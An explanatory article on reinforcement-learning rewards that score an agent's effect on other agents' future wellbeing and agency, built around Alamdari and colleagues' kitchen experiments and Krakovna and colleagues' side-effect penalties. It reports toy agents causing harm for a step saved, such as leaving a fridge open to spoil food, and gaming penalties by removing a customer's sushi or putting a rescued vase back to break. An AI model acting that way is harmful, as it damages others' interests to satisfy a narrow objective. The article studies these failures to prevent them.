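# Auxiliary rewards for other agents' future agency and wellbeing in reinforcement learning

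## What does it mean to reward an agent for its effect on others?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest total of a numerical signal, the reward. A designer writes the reward, usually with one task in mind. Some researchers add a second term, an auxiliary reward, that scores the agent's actions by how well other people or machines can expect to fare afterwards and what they can still do. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes such a reward for an agent working in a place that others will use after it, and illustrates the problem with a kitchen shared by university students. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) places a robot chef in that kitchen, with counters to clean, milk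 to leave for the next person and severe allergies to keep in mind.

### Learning from reward

Suppose the robot's task is to cook one meal. A state is a description of the kitchen at one moment, such as where the robot stands, what is on the stove, and whether the fridge door is open. An action is something the robot can do, such as taking a step or picking up a pan. Each action moves the kitchen from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance (an egg may break), and after each action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. In the kitchen experiments of Alamdari and colleagues, an agent lost one point for every action, so it did best for itself by finishing in as few steps as possible. Once the meal is ready, the robot is in a terminal state, which it cannot leave and which yields no more reward. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards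 make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. Learning means improving the policy, and the yardstick is the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

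The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the eleventh reward has about 35% of the weight of the first. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is like a one-in-ten chance at every step that somebody switches the robot off. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A meal ends, so $\gamma$ can be 1 here, and a twelve-step meal has a return of −12.

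The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

With six steps left in the recipe, the robot is in a state worth −6 to it. The student who cooks next also has a value function over states of the same kitchen. If she needs ten steps to make dinner, a tidy kitchen is worth −10 to her, and one where she must first wash four pans is worth −14. The robot's choices determine which kitchen she finds, so a designer who can estimate her value function can reward the robot according to the value, to her, of the state it leaves behind.

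### What the task reward leaves out

If the robot is trained only on its task reward, it has no reason to avoid causing her trouble. Say that it needs twelve steps to cook if it leaves the fridge open and thirteen if it closes the door. With a reward of −1 per step, leaving the door open gives a return of −12 instead of −13, so the robot learns to leave it open. Alamdari and colleagues ran this case as one of their kitchen tests. The agent with the ordinary reward successfully learned to maximize its return, which meant leaving the fridge open. The food spoiled, and the next agent could not do its task.

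The spoiled food is a side effect, a change that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the general account that later work quotes. Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could also break many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives the rest no weight, so an agent that maximises it may do great damage for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the environment often reflects people's preferences and disruption tends to move it away from them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge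 of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes side effects to the agent's model of its surroundings, which is bound to be incomplete in any complex setting. On this account, more careful design would make side effects rarer but would not eliminate them.

One remedy is to penalise any change, for instance by the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this penalty would resist changes from every source, including other people's actions. In the kitchen, it would have a reason to stop the students from cooking.

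That failure suggests that change was the wrong thing to measure. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities", and added that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. "Externality" is a term from economics. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a spillover from an activity that puts uncompensated costs on third parties, which the person responsible does not bear and the market price does not reflect, though spillovers can also be beneficial. *LOPT* (2023) defines an externality in reinforcement learning as the unintended effect of one agent's actions on the rewards of others, and proposes economists' usual remedy, a tax that makes the agent's private cost match the social cost.

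Whether a change is an externality depends on who comes next. In Peanut, another of Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen tests, cooking contaminates the room. One step of cleaning is enough for most agents, but an agent with allergies cannot cook until somebody has spent two steps disinfecting. The physical change is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on the room could not distinguish them.

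Agents built on language models run into the same problem in office work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another when a favour can harm an absent team. Without a penalty, 43.9% of the favours that served as traps harmed that team. An explicit penalty for this harm reduced the figure to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Part of the reduction in harm therefore came from making the agents less helpful.

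### A reward with two terms

The proposal of Alamdari and colleagues is to score the interests of the others directly. Leaving discounting aside, the acting agent (the one that is learning) tries to maximise

$$\alpha_1 \times (\text{its own return}) \;+\; \alpha_2 \times (\text{the prospects of others in the state it leaves behind})$$

The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary task reward. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, the agent ignores its own task reward. Versions of the formula differ in how they turn the prospects of several possible people into one score.

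Suppose the robot takes 12 steps if it leaves the fridge open and 13 if it closes it, and the student's dinner takes 10 steps if the food is fresh and 40 if she has to go out and buy more. With both coefficients at 1, the robot's total reward is −12 − 40 = −52 if it leaves the door open and −13 − 10 = −23 if it closes it, so it closes the door. With the other coefficient still at 1, it would do so for any $\alpha_2$ above 1/30, because the extra step lowers its own reward by one point and raises the student's by thirty. When Alamdari and colleagues trained their agent with both coefficients at 1, it took the one extra step, and the next agent finished as quickly as it would have in an untouched kitchen.

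This reward would also fall for a contaminated counter or a missing salt shaker, provided that the next person's plans depend on them, because it doesn't mention fridges specifically. The advantage over a list of forbidden acts is that the designer doesn't have to foresee every kind of damage. The designer does have to supply a reasonable estimate of what others will want to do in the kitchen, which is also hard. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of other people were still a long way off. Alamdari and colleagues require less than a full model. Their method uses a set of possible value functions with a probability for each, which need not specify how many people there are or what actions they can take.

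### Wellbeing and agency

In this scheme another agent's wellbeing is the return it can expect, which is a rather thin technical stand-in. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast theories on which welfare consists of good and bad experiences with theories on which it consists of satisfied preferences, and find the two hard to separate in practice. Expected return is closer to the preference view, since a reward function can be read as a list of what someone wants and how much. But it tracks those wants only as well as the designer has guessed them. If the reward function subtracts a point for every step, wellbeing in the kitchen means finishing dinner quickly, and a student who likes to cook slowly on a Sunday counts as badly off.

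A reward can also score other people's agency, the range of things they are still able to do or bring about. Alamdari and colleagues aim to account for both wellbeing and agency in their 2024 paper. They first use value functions as a proxy for both together, then offer a separate measure of agency based on options, the technical term for skills or tasks that can be started only from certain states. Frying an egg, for example, needs a pan within reach and an egg in the fridge. A score of this kind depends on which of their options others could still start once the robot is done, regardless of the return those options would bring.

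The two scores move together for most of the robot's choices. Spoiled food in the fridge, for example, lowers both the student's expected return and the number of dishes she can make. But when the robot cooks for her, one score can rise while the other falls. Suppose it leaves her a finished dinner every evening, so that she needs two steps to fetch a plate instead of ten to cook. Her expected return rises from −10 to −2, a large improvement by the measure of wellbeing. After a year without practice, she can no longer cook. Her expected return is still −2, because it is calculated as if the plate will always be there, but the number of dishes she could start by herself has fallen to zero. A wellbeing score would reflect this loss only if the designer had allowed for evenings without the robot. Neither score can reflect it if the state describes the pans and the food but not what the student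 knows how to do.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Alamdari and colleagues want the agent to protect the agency of others "in service of" their welfare, so they value agency for what it leads to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that agency needs its own term, separate from reward and on a level with it, because a system that serves people's intentions also shapes them. People who come to want only what the system provides are easy to satisfy, so a system that aims at satisfaction will tend to narrow what people want. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the objection that any sensible instruction implicitly asks the system not to strip people of control, and answer that optimisation does not protect implicit requirements.

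Their evidence comes from simple simulations in which a learning system recommends actions to a simulated person. When the system could affect the person's values at all, those values shifted drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. This shows that the effect can occur in a small model, but not how common it is among real users. They also concede that modelling the future agency of many people would require a lot of computation. Still, they identify an effect that a wellbeing score is poorly suited to detect, since the score takes the other person's wants as given.

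The distinction between agency and wellbeing is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Agency and capability expansion* (2014) describes it as central to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that capabilities are the things people can do or be if they choose, and functionings are the capabilities they have realised. What the computer scientists call agency is close to Sen's capabilities. In Sen's approach, the same resource also gives different people different capabilities, depending on their circumstances, so salt on the top shelf is more useful to a tall student than to a short one.

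### One learner, and others who come later

Rewarding an agent for its effect on others requires a setting in which "the prospects of others" has a definite meaning. Alamdari and colleagues chose a deliberately simple one. Only one agent learns, and the others follow fixed policies that it can neither control nor influence with incentives. The others act only after the learning agent has reached a terminal state. In the cooking example, the robot cooks and leaves before the students come in.

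Joint learning, in which several agents learn together how to act, was rejected because some of the agents are often people, and a robot cannot compel people to cooperate consistently and rationally, or at all. A method that requires everyone's participation would be of little use in a student kitchen, so the agent has to be considerate by its own efforts. This also keeps the problem a single Markov decision process, to which standard algorithms apply, because other agents with fixed policies are part of the learner's environment. The experiments used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the return to expect from each action in each state, in small grid worlds where the "students" were also programs.

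Scoring only the final state is a simplification that misses temporary effects on others. The preprint version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it needs it. Anyone else who wants the tool must wait, but the score doesn't reflect this if the tool is back in place at the end. For such cases, the preprint offers a variant in which everyone acts at once and the acting agent receives, at every step, a weighted share of the rewards that the others are believed to be getting. This variant requires an estimate of the others' reward functions, while the sequential version requires only their value functions. It also keeps the others' policies fixed.

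A method that assumes other agents' policies are fixed can't account for them adapting. A student who finds the kitchen clean every evening may well stop cleaning it herself, but the robot would keep using an estimate of how she used to behave. Only methods designed for settings where other agents also learn could take this change into account.

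## How is a reward built from what others can expect to gain?

With the other agents' policies fixed, and nobody else in the kitchen until the robot has gone, the robot can change the students' prospects only through the state in which it leaves the room. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add the auxiliary reward to the robot's last step. When action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

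$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the task reward (−1 for every step in the kitchen), $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the caring coefficients. The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains a finite number of possible value functions, each of which gives every state a number, and $P$ gives each function a probability. The function $F$, which Alamdari and colleagues (2024) call an aggregation function, turns all of these numbers into a single score for the final state.

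Suppose that the set contains only a student's value function, which assigns −10 to a tidy kitchen and −14 to one with four dirty pans, and that $\gamma$ and both coefficients are 1. If the robot cooks in twelve steps and leaves the pans, its first eleven rewards are −1 each and its last is −1 − 14 = −15, for a return of −26. If it spends four more steps washing up, its return is −16 − 10 = −26. The robot has no preference between the two, because washing up adds four steps at −1 each and raises the student's value by 4. With $\alpha_2$ slightly above 1, it would wash the pans.

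### Why the score comes at the end

A value function already adds up all the reward that a person can expect from a given state onwards. If the robot received the student's −10 after each of its own twelve steps, the same dinner would be counted twelve times. The robot would also lose reward for leaving the fridge open halfway through the recipe, even though nobody else was there to be affected. Adding the student's value only once, at the end, avoids both problems. The robot can then make a mess while it cooks without losing reward, provided that it clears up before it finishes.

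The score is multiplied by $\gamma$ because it takes the place of the next state's value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. When the next state is terminal, the agent's own future value is zero, so the second term drops out. The augmented reward replaces that term with $\gamma$ times what others can expect to gain, as if the episode continued with another agent acting.

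A reward given on the last step can still influence the first action. In Q-learning, the estimated return for the last action includes that reward, the estimate for the action before it includes that later estimate, and so on back to the start. The experiments used $\gamma = 1$, so the reward was not discounted at earlier steps.

In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues note that for this approach to work, the agent must be able to tell when it is in a terminal state. It must also have a reason to reach one, since with some rewards it could put off a bad score for ever by never finishing. The next person can arrive some time after the robot leaves. If the students come the next morning, and there is a known chance that someone has eaten the eggs overnight, the designer can define $V(s')$ as an average over the states in which they might find the kitchen.

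### Value functions in place of a list of people

Suppose a set contains two value functions, each with probability one half. The first gives how much each kitchen is worth to someone who wants to make soup, and the second how much it is worth to someone who wants to bake bread. The set could describe one student who hasn't decided what to make, or two students of whom only one will come. The robot's reward is the same in both cases, because $F$ depends only on the values and their probabilities. Alamdari and colleagues also allow anything between these readings, and a value function in the set may be an aggregate for several people, so the designer doesn't need to know how many people the set represents.

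The probabilities add up to one, so a score that weights values by probability is an average over people and doesn't grow with their number. If both students cook every evening, the total harm from the robot's mess is twice the average, and the designer would have to double $\alpha_2$ to make up for it. The set also doesn't identify the agents, so giving one named person more weight than another requires a different version of the formula, with a separate coefficient for each agent.

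To obtain the value functions in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues first trained the other agents on their own tasks. This fixed those agents' policies and supplied the set of value functions. They then trained the acting agent. In most of the experiments, the acting agent was certain of the future value function, so the set had only one member. This training method can't be used when the other agent is a person, such as a student. For real settings, the preprint suggests watching the environment over time, simulation or crowdsourcing, but it doesn't try to solve the problem of acquiring a realistic distribution.

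### Expected and worst-case return

Once the set has more than one member, the choice of $F$ matters. The simplest choice is the expected future return, which weights each value by its probability:

$$F_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Another choice is the worst-case future return, the lowest value that any function in the set gives to the final state:

$$F_{\text{worst}} = \min_{V\in\mathcal{V}:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

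Suppose the robot has finished with the only large pan and can put it on a high hook by the stove or in a low cupboard, at the same cost to itself. The next cook is probably a student who works standing up, but may be one who uses a wheelchair. These invented values give the worth of each final state to each of them:

| Where the robot leaves the pan | Standing student (probability 0.8) | Student in a wheelchair (probability 0.2) | Expected return | Worst-case return |
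|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hook | −10 | −20 | −12 | −20 |
| Low cupboard | −13 | −12 | −12.8 | −13 |

With expected return, the robot uses the hook because −12 is better than −12.8. The hook is likely to save the standing student three steps and unlikely to make the other student walk eight more. With worst-case return, the robot uses the cupboard because −13 is better than −20.

The two rules also respond differently to new information. With expected return, the robot switches to the cupboard once the probability of the wheelchair user rises above 3/11, or about 27%. With worst-case return, a probability of one in a million is enough, because the minimum is taken over every value function that isn't ruled out. The preprint recommends worst-case return for avoiding rare disasters, and this rule suits a kitchen where one possible visitor has a severe allergy. But it makes the robot's behaviour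 depend heavily on whom the designer thought to include. If the set contains somebody who will be at −100 whatever the robot does, and nobody else ever falls that low, the score is −100 for every final state and gives the robot no reason to be considerate to anyone.

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with six agents who share a doll in a grid world. Each agent enters by its own door, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere and goes out the way it came, losing one point per step. The acting agent's set contained the agents' value functions, all equally probable, and its $\alpha_2$ was 10. With expected return, the best policy was to leave the doll as close as possible to the majority. With worst-case return, it was to leave the doll where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. With the task reward alone, the agent had no incentive to leave the doll behind and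 walked out with it. Both definitions of $F$ reward the agent for making others better off than it found them, whereas a third definition in the same paper only penalises making them worse off.

### Scoring the agent's own future tasks

The idea of rewarding an agent for the future it leaves behind came from earlier work on the agent's own future. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind observe that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box can no longer put flowers in the vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent for remaining able to do a range of possible later tasks.

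Each possible task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, which brings a reward of 1, while all other states bring 0. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy takes to get from state $s$ to that goal, the value of the state for the task is

$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and a goal a hundred steps away about 0.37. A goal that the agent can no longer reach is worth nothing. Writing $p(i)$ for the probability of task $i$, the full reward is

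$$r_K(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \beta\,D(s')\sum_i p(i)\,V_i^*(s')$$

The factor $D(s')$ is 1 on the agent's last step and $1-\gamma$ on every earlier one, because $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task ends there and a new one begins. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability, so the designer doesn't have to guess what people will want. They tried values of the weight $\beta$ from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still did its current task.

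The future-task reward worked well in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to the side, which took slightly longer. An agent with only the task reward pushed the box into the corner. So did an agent with an extra reward for being able to return to the starting state, because it lost that reward whichever way it pushed and the corner route was shorter. The agent with the future-task reward took the longer route, since some possible tasks involved moving the box. It also went around a vase, and in a puzzle with two boxes it caused no side effects, while the agent with only the task reward caused two per episode. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural network that estimated the values reduced the average from three side effects to about one. In a world where other people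 act, the same reward can make an agent interfere with them. Krakovna and colleagues added a reference state to address this problem.

The future-task reward looks rather different from the reward of Alamdari and colleagues, but without discounting it is a special case. To see this, set $\gamma = 1$ in $r_K$. The factor $D(s')$ is then zero before the end, so the agent receives only $r_1$ until its last step, which brings

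$$r_1(s,a,s') + \beta\sum_i p(i)\,V_i^*(s')$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and expected return for $F$, the augmented reward likewise consists of $\alpha_1 r_1$ alone until the last step, which brings

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \alpha_2\sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s')$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = \beta$, the two rewards differ only in what they sum over. They are equal if $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of the agent's own functions $V_i^*$ and $P(V)$ is the total probability of all tasks whose value function is $V$.

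The reverse doesn't hold, because $\mathcal{V}$ may also contain value functions of agents who have different abilities, who act suboptimally, or whose rewards are more complicated than a single point for reaching a goal. The two rewards coincide at $\gamma = 1$, which Krakovna and colleagues exclude by defining $\gamma$ as less than 1. At $\gamma = 1$, $V_i^*$ depends only on whether the agent can reach the goal, not on how far away it is, since 1 to any power is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives a hundredth of the score on every step before the last, so it has some reason to keep its options open along the way as well as at the end.

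### Four kitchen tests

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it matters whose future the agent considers. They built four versions of a kitchen in which agents collect ingredients and prepare food, and compared three acting agents in each. The first had only the task reward. The second had the augmented reward with expected return, using the next agent's value function and setting both coefficients to 1. The third had the same formula, but its value functions described how well the acting agent itself would do if it returned to do the next agent's task.

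They call this third agent a Krakovna-style baseline, though it differs slightly from the 2020 method. It uses no reference state, and its value functions subtract a point for every step, so distance affects the values even without discounting. These changes make the comparison cleaner, because the second and third agents differ only in whose abilities the value functions describe.

The table gives step differences, which are how many more steps an agent took than it would have needed to do its task from the initial state without considering anyone else. The first number in each pair is for the acting agent and the second is for the next agent. An ∞ means the next agent could not do its task, and a negative number means it finished sooner.

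| Acting agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Plus its own expected return on the next task | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Plus the next agent's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the open-fridge case, the acting agent has the same abilities as its successor, so its own prospects perfectly predict the successor's. Both augmented rewards therefore lead the acting agent to close the door.

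In Peanut, the acting agent has no allergies and its successor does. Suppose that the acting agent could cook again in twelve steps in a clean kitchen and not at all in a contaminated one. With one step of cleaning, it loses a point but makes its own cooking possible again, which raises the value of its future to −12. With a second step, which would complete the disinfection, it would lose another point and the value of its own future would stay at −12. It therefore stops after the first step, and the next agent can't cook. A higher caring coefficient would not help, because it multiplies the improvement in the acting agent's own prospects, which is zero for the second step. Only a value function in which the second step makes a difference can change the result. The agent with such a value function took both steps, and its successor cooked without delay.

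The harm is milder in the salt example. If the acting agent doesn't put the salt shaker on a shelf, the next agent is stuck, and both augmented rewards prevent this. But the acting agent is tall, so when its reward considers only its own return to the kitchen, it has no reason to avoid the top shelf, and the shorter agent who comes next loses a step. When the reward considers the next agent instead, the acting agent chooses a lower shelf. Putting the salt away takes it one step under either reward.

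In the Cookies example, both rewards lead the acting agent to help without being asked. The next agent wants to bake, and preheating takes two steps, one to turn on the oven and one to wait. The acting agent has no use for the oven but turns it on before leaving, which takes one step and saves the next agent two. With $\alpha_1$ at 1, this is worth doing for any $\alpha_2$ above one half. Because the value function counts only steps, it omits the danger of leaving a hot oven unattended.

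These results demonstrate a mechanism but don't measure how often it would matter. Alamdari and colleagues designed the four kitchens to bring out particular properties of the rewards. Every kitchen was deterministic, and the acting agent knew its successor's value function with certainty. In Peanut, this means knowing about the allergy. An agent using the same formula with the value function of a student without allergies would clean once and leave, just like the baseline. The baseline also has the advantage, not reflected in the table, that an agent can learn its own value functions by practising, without any information about other people. That is enough if the next user is much like the agent, as in Salad.

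### Rewards during the episode

For students who cook at the same time as the robot, the preprint by Alamdari and colleagues replaces the payment at the end with a share of the others' rewards at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

Here $i$ runs over the other agents, $r_j^{(i)}$ is one of the reward functions that agent $i$ may have, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that it is the real one. The inner sum is agent $i$'s expected reward in this step, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on that agent.

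Suppose the robot needs the only sharp knife for the first four of its twelve steps. It can keep the knife until it leaves, or spend an extra step putting it back as soon as it is done with it. A student who loses a point for every step can finish ten steps after she gets the knife. If the robot keeps it, she finishes at step 22, and the robot's total is $-12 - 22\alpha_2$. If the robot puts it back at step 5, she finishes at step 15, and its total is $-13 - 15\alpha_2$. The robot therefore returns the knife early whenever $\alpha_2$ is above 1/7. This requires that the robot keep receiving its share after it has finished, until she has finished too. The formula then also covers others who arrive only after the robot has left.

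In this version, the designer needs to know each person's reward function, which contains only what she wants, rather than her value function, which also reflects what she is able and likely to do. The acting agent has to learn the rest by working alongside her. A reward function may be easier to supply, since it is simpler to guess that a student dislikes waiting than to calculate how long her dinner will take from every possible state of the kitchen. But the designer must now list each person present, which the value-function version did not require. The learning problem also becomes larger, because a state must describe what everyone is doing. When Alamdari and colleagues put two agents into one of their test worlds at the same time, they removed some actions to keep the number of states manageable.

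*Be Considerate* and its variants use value functions to compare whole outcomes, whereas the later *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses them to judge single actions. The agent imagines several value functions and, before each action, compares the action's value under each one with the value of doing nothing. The penalty is the average of the drops, so doing nothing incurs no penalty, and the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode to learn that it has done harm.

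*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) deals with agents that can't observe one another's rewards. Each agent keeps a running total of the rewards it estimates every other agent has received, giving older rewards gradually less weight. A total of past rewards can be misleading. For example, an agent that has just cleaned a river looks worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it. One variant therefore adds an estimate of future rewards, which the agent gets by applying its own value function to the other agent's next observation. The agent doesn't need to know the other's value function, but it must assume that the other's prospects are the same as its own would be in that position, an assumption that failed in Peanut and Salt.

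## Should the agent be rewarded for helping, or only penalised for harm?

When the score is expected return, the robot gains as much from saving a student four steps as from not costing her four. That is why the agent in the Cookies test turned on an oven it had no use for. Alamdari and colleagues call such help a positive side effect. A designer who only wanted to stop the robot from doing damage may not want to pay for it, and their third definition of $F$ doesn't:

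$$F_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial state, the kitchen as the robot found it. For each value function, the formula uses the lower of the values of the initial and final states. The score therefore falls if the robot leaves somebody worse off, but does not rise if it leaves them better off.

### One student's gain and another's loss

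Suppose the robot has borrowed the blender from its shelf and can put it back or leave it on the counter with equal effort. The next student is equally likely to be making a smoothie or baking bread. Leaving the blender out would suit a student making a smoothie, but one baking bread would have to clear a space for her dough.

| Where the blender ends up | Smoothie | Bread | Expected return | Negative-change score |
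|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its shelf, as before | −10 | −12 | −11 | −11 |
| On the counter | −4 | −14 | −9 | −12 |

With expected return, the robot leaves the blender on the counter, because the six steps saved outweigh the two lost. With the negative-change score, the −4 counts as −10, the average is −12, and the robot puts the blender back. It would still put the blender back if the counter saved the smoothie-maker nine steps, because the formula takes the minimum for each value function before averaging.

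The same score can be written as

$$F_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s_0) \;-\; \sum_{V} P(V)\,\max\big(V(s_0)-V(s'),\,0\big)$$

The first sum is −11 whatever the robot does, so only the second sum, the expected loss, can affect its choice. If the robot leaves the blender on the counter, the expected loss is half of two steps, or 1. The robot weighs this loss against its own convenience, so with both caring coefficients at 1, it would leave the blender on the counter if putting it back took two extra steps.

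Alamdari and colleagues remark in their preprint that the best policy might still cause harm while "doing just enough good to counterbalance" it. The blender example shows that help for one person can't offset harm to another when they have separate value functions, but help and harm can offset each other within one person's value function. Suppose the robot uses up the milk, which adds three steps to the baker's work, and then lays out her baking tins, which saves her three. Her value is −12 before and after, so the robot loses nothing. Laying out the tins takes the robot one step and avoids an expected loss of 1.5, whereas fetching more milk might take five steps. It therefore uses the milk and lays out the tins, and it gains nothing by saving her a fourth step. She is no worse off if her value function is accurate, but she is worse off if she minds the missing milk for a reason that a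 count of steps leaves out.

One person's gain can also cancel another's loss if the designer merges their value functions. A single value function that averages the two students' values gives the initial kitchen −11 and the kitchen with the blender on the counter −9, so the baker's loss disappears. Alamdari and colleagues allow such aggregates, but a designer who chooses this score to protect individuals has to keep their value functions separate.

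### Where to leave the doll

The doll experiment described earlier compares all three definitions on one map, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10$. Under expected return, the best place for the doll was near most of the six agents, while under worst-case return it was a place that shortened the longest walk. Under the negative-change score, Alamdari and colleagues found that the best policy was to leave the doll where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6.

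The size of $\alpha_2$ helps to explain the difference. Every agent walks to the doll and back, so each step farther away lowers its return by two points. If a move brings the doll one step closer to five doors and one step farther from the sixth, the auxiliary reward based on expected return rises by $10 \times (10-2)/6$, or about 13 points, which is enough to justify a fairly long detour. The negative-change score ignores the five gains, so the reward falls by $10 \times 2/6$, or about 3 points. With the task reward alone, the agent walks out with the doll, but with the negative-change score it has no reason to, since that would make everyone else worse off.

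With the version based only on the acting agent's own future tasks, the agent instead left the doll at its own door, where it would be handy on a second visit.

### Worse off than when?

A penalty for making people worse off needs a reference state, and the initial state is the simplest choice. It works for the blender and the doll because nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared the initial state with two alternatives in small worlds where things also change by themselves.

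Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties based on the initial state in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so equally quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the initial state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish away. With the two more refined penalties, the agent removed the dish and scored 0 on a scale where 1 meant ideal behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

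This problem remains when the robot is scored on other people's prospects instead of the state of the room. If one student eats the last eggs while the robot is cooking, the next student's value falls below $V(s_0)$, and the robot would have scored better by hiding the eggs. In the sequential setting of Alamdari and colleagues, nobody else acts until the robot has finished, so only natural changes, such as ice melting, could cause this problem.

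The second candidate is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so his meal brings no penalty. But suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken. Some methods therefore penalise the intact vase as a deviation at every step, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Penalties that counted only lost possibilities, without discounting, avoided offsetting because lifting the vase off destroyed no possibilities. A negative-change score based on other people's values should likewise cause offsetting only if somebody loses from the rescue.

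The third candidate is the state that would result if the agent had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step. The agent is then penalised only once for each action, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. To include delayed effects, the method simulates what happens if the agent does nothing more, once after the real action and once after doing nothing instead. In their 2020 work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where even this version fails. An agent must open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no reason to close it.

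For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends measuring from the start and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent is rewarded for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it, it loses reward by putting the vase back. The designer must also decide what "doing nothing" means. For an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty that uses the crash as its baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee on the seats.

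### Stopping other people from changing things

Taking the customer's sushi is an example of interference. Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero and comparing every possible policy with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. If any policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline, the agent has an incentive to interfere, because it can gain by acting even when it has no task.

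Their future-task reward created this incentive in its simple form, because later tasks might involve the sushi. To remove it, they imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy for as long as the real agent has been acting. Both then set out for the same later goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imagined one $n'$, the task is worth

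$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n},\,\gamma^{n'}\big)$$

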